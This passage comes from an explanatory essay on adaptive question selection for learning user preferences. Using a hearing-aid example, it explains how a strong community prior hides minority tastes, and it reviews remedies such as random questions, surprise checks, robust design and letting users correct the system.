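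Variance reduction misses the same difference because it starts from the same community prior, in which the weight on noise reduction has a variance of only about 0.04. Treble questions score higher until the variance of the treble weight falls to about the same level, which takes about 120 of them. Information gain would give nearly the same ranking. This is a sensible use of ten questions for most new users, since they do like noise reduction and asking about it would reveal very little. It works badly for the minority who don't, because the system continues to assume that they do.

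Raising γ doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty can only lower a question's score. A fourth answer in favor of treble would lower the treble questions' scores to −0.01, and a question about noise reduction would then rank first by default. But a realistic pool covers dozens of attributes, so some other question that divides the community would usually still score above zero. The noise-reduction question would also tie with every other question on which earlier users agree, including those where they are all indifferent.

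Real recordings usually differ in several attributes at once, so some questions about treble also involve noise reduction. These questions help only a little in learning the noise reduction weight. Suppose a user who likes treble rejects a setting with more of both. The system lowers each weight in proportion to its prior variance, so the treble weight falls 25 times as much as the noise reduction weight, and the system wrongly estimates that the user probably doesn't like treble.

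### Experiments with wrong models and wrong priors

The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains why a system that chooses its questions is more sensitive to a wrong model. The system uses the same model to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. It accounts for uncertainty within the model but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, and it occasionally gets stuck asking similar questions.

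In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested the effect on simulated people who accepted or declined gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The system chose its questions from 200 gambles by information gain. It assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes. When the simulated people did follow it, the chosen questions led to accurate predictions sooner than random ones.

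In other runs, people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, with settings that the system's model couldn't reproduce. Over 100 questions, the system then predicted consistently worse with chosen questions than with random ones. This disadvantage was generally greater the further people's behavior was from anything the model could express. It arises for the same reason that a straight line fitted to data from one stretch of a curve matches that stretch well and the rest badly. Data from the whole range would give a line that fits better overall.

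*Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023) examines the case where the model is right and the prior is wrong, as in the noise-reduction example. It distinguishes the information a question is expected to provide under the prior from the information it provides on average in the real population. The second quantity includes a term called surprisal, which is the KL divergence of people's real answers from the predicted ones. For our unusual user, surprisal is 0.46 nats on a noise-reduction question, yet the Committee criterion scores that question at zero. The system can't calculate surprisal in advance, because that requires knowing how the user would really answer.

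Their simulations were more encouraging than the example. In one, the system estimated a student's ability from 31 test questions, and it did better by choosing its questions with a wrong prior than by asking a fixed set with the right one. In a memory test where it had to estimate two unknown numbers, chosen questions beat fixed ones when both started from the same prior. However, fixed questions with the right prior generally did better than chosen questions with a misleading one.

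These results don't rule out the blind spot. Every question in the ability test depends on the one number the system has wrong, so any answer gives the system information about it. The memory test has only two numbers, and every answer depends on at least one of them. In a preference model with forty weights, the system can choose many questions that don't depend on a particular weight. *Knowing what to know* also found a case where choosing questions made results worse, when the goal was to decide which of several models described a person. Misleading priors could favor the wrong model, and the chosen questions then increased the support for it.

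The tests of AI assistants have had little chance to detect the problem. Bose and colleagues, who built CAPE, excluded from their benchmark any criterion that fewer than three users cared about, to keep their results statistically sound. This was reasonable, but it removed the rarest preferences, which a system trained on earlier users is most likely to miss.

### What the next user inherits

After the session, the new user's data becomes part of the community data used for the next person. The system has no answers from this user about noise reduction, so the posterior for that weight is still the prior, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. Once the EM algorithm has converged, such a user has no effect on the community's estimate for noise reduction. Even if a thousand people used the system this way and a hundred of them disliked noise reduction, the prior for that weight would still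 depend only on the original four users.

A cruder system that stored each person's estimated weights as if they were known would do worse, because it would count every newcomer it hadn't asked about noise reduction as another person who likes it. Suppose the original four estimates had a variance of 0.04. Adding 16 such newcomers, all recorded at the average, would reduce the variance to 0.008, making the prior five times as precise without any new answers about noise reduction.

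*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies a related process in which a model's own labels enter its later training data alongside labels from people. Retraining on the growing dataset made the model more accurate but more biased. A developer who monitors only average accuracy could miss the increase in bias.

Even when all the answers come from people, the choice of questions shapes the data. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) analyzes a system that repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about, and finds that the system concentrates on an increasingly extreme and unrepresentative part of the data. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that examples chosen to train one model may be poor training data for another. If a hearing-aid company later adopted a better utility model, the answers it had already collected might be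 less useful because the questions were chosen for the old model.

Statistical correction can remove some of the bias that comes from choosing which questions to ask. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) weights each chosen example to offset how the system selected it, which removes the bias from the training objective. But this correction can be ineffective or even harmful when training large neural networks, and it cannot supply answers that the system never collected.

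Some people also drop out of the data because they stop using the system. In a simulation in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), users stay on a platform only if its algorithm makes a positive decision about them, and the remaining users become less representative over time. Similarly, if hearing aid users with unusual tastes get poor settings and give up early, the system never gets the answers that could have corrected its prior.

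### Asking some questions at random

Reserving some questions for random choice is an unreliable way to find one person's unusual preference, because the chance of asking about the relevant attribute depends on how much of the pool concerns it. If half the pool concerns noise reduction, three random questions have an 88% chance of including at least one about it. If the pool is spread evenly over forty attributes, the chance drops to 7%, and it takes 28 random questions to raise it above one half.

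Random questions could be more useful for the community's data. With 1,000 newcomers and three random questions each, the system would collect about 75 answers on every attribute. But most of these would be single answers from different people, which can't show how tastes vary. If a tenth of people have a weight of −1 on noise reduction and the rest have a weight of 1, about 68% of answers favor the stronger setting, the same as if everyone had a weight of 0.78. Asking each newcomer all three questions about one randomly chosen attribute would be more informative.

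Bose and colleagues tested a compromise in which the system picks questions at random but favors those with higher scores. This worked about as well as always asking the highest-scoring question, though they didn't report whether it helped unusual users. In one common version, softmax selection, a question with score *s* has a probability proportional to *e*^(*s*/*τ*), where a larger *τ* makes the choice more random. In our example, the chance that the first question is about noise reduction is 23% if *τ* is 0.1 and 0.2% if *τ* is 0.02.

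Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues also recommend exploratory questions as protection against a wrong model. Their simulations compared chosen questions with random ones but did not test a mixture of the two.

### Checking for surprises

A system can also compare each answer with its prediction and widen the prior if the answers are too surprising. In the example, the system gave the three treble answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.66, so none was surprising. The check can't reveal anything about noise reduction until the system asks about it, so the system also needs to ask some random questions.

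Suppose the system does ask three questions about noise reduction, and the user picks the weaker setting each time. Someone with a weight of 1 would do that only 2% of the time. With the original prior, the estimated weight falls only from 1 to 0.91. If the system widens the prior variance to 1, the estimate falls to −0.29.

Widening the prior also affects the next question, but only under some rules. Variance reduction now scores noise reduction at 0.141, compared with 0.128 for treble after three treble answers, so the system would ask about noise reduction next. Under the Committee criterion, the noise-reduction question's score drops to −0.19, because the user's model is now far from the community's average and the committee still agrees. A developer who adds a surprise check to the Committee criterion would therefore also have to change the criterion itself.

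The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the simulations in *Knowing what to know*, priors that were wide from the start recovered from a mismatch faster than narrow ones, but the researchers didn't test a system that widens its prior after a surprise.

Coherence, the signal Xu and colleagues suggest for VISTA, is a broader check because it could flag an odd combination of answers even if each answer is common. They haven't tested using it to ask more questions or to change how strongly the system personalizes its responses. In our example, the user would look normal as long as all the questions were about treble. Even if the system flagged this user, extra questions chosen by the same rule would mostly be about treble.

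### Designing questions to expose mistakes

A system can look for questions that would expose a mistake instead of waiting for a surprise. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a score for how well an experiment would distinguish between competing models. In our example, one model could set the user's weight on noise reduction to 1 and another could set it to −1. If the two are equally plausible, a noise-reduction question provides 0.11 nats of information about which is right, while a treble question provides none.

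However, the developer has to think of the second model and give it a high enough probability. If the system assigns it only 3%, the information falls to 0.013 nats, and the question again looks hardly worth asking. To find rare preferences, the developer has to treat them as more likely than they are when choosing some of the questions.

Other methods try to make question choice less sensitive to mistakes, but they don't necessarily remove this blind spot. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a game against an opponent who can alter both the prior and the answer model within a fixed limit. The system picks the question that is most informative in the worst case. This guards against questions that are less informative than predicted, but the noise-reduction question would be more informative than predicted. Its worst-case score can't be higher than its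 ordinary score, which is already close to zero.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the model of how people answer with a loss function. In experiments, the method did about as well as the standard one when that model was right and tended to do better when that model was wrong. But it starts from a prior, so a narrow prior on noise reduction could still steer questions toward treble.

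Assuming that people's answers are noisier than they really are also helped in Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues' simulations. When they fitted straight lines to curved data, this assumption removed the disadvantage of chosen questions. Almost all of the improvement came from less confident predictions, not from better questions. In our example, the assumption would make the system more cautious about noise reduction but wouldn't lead it to ask about that feature.

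### Letting people correct the system

The unusual user could say that they don't like noise reduction. This is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on the system asking the right question. But if the system treats the statement as one more noisy comparison, the estimated weight drops only from 1 to 0.97. When a user corrects it directly, the system has to replace the community prior for that preference or at least widen it considerably.

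If the system shows users its predictions, they can also correct the ones it didn't ask about. With CAPE, for example, reading the ten predictions that its five questions didn't cover and changing the wrong ones might take less effort than answering ten more questions. Bose and colleagues recommend that such systems let users correct inferred preferences and tell them when a response relies on inference. They did not test this, and instructed their main simulated users to give short answers and volunteer nothing.

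Corrections work best for preferences that people can put into words, such as wanting fewer jokes or more detail. A hearing-aid wearer may notice that voices sound dull without knowing whether noise reduction or too little treble is the cause. To find out, the system would still have to play two settings that differ only in noise reduction.
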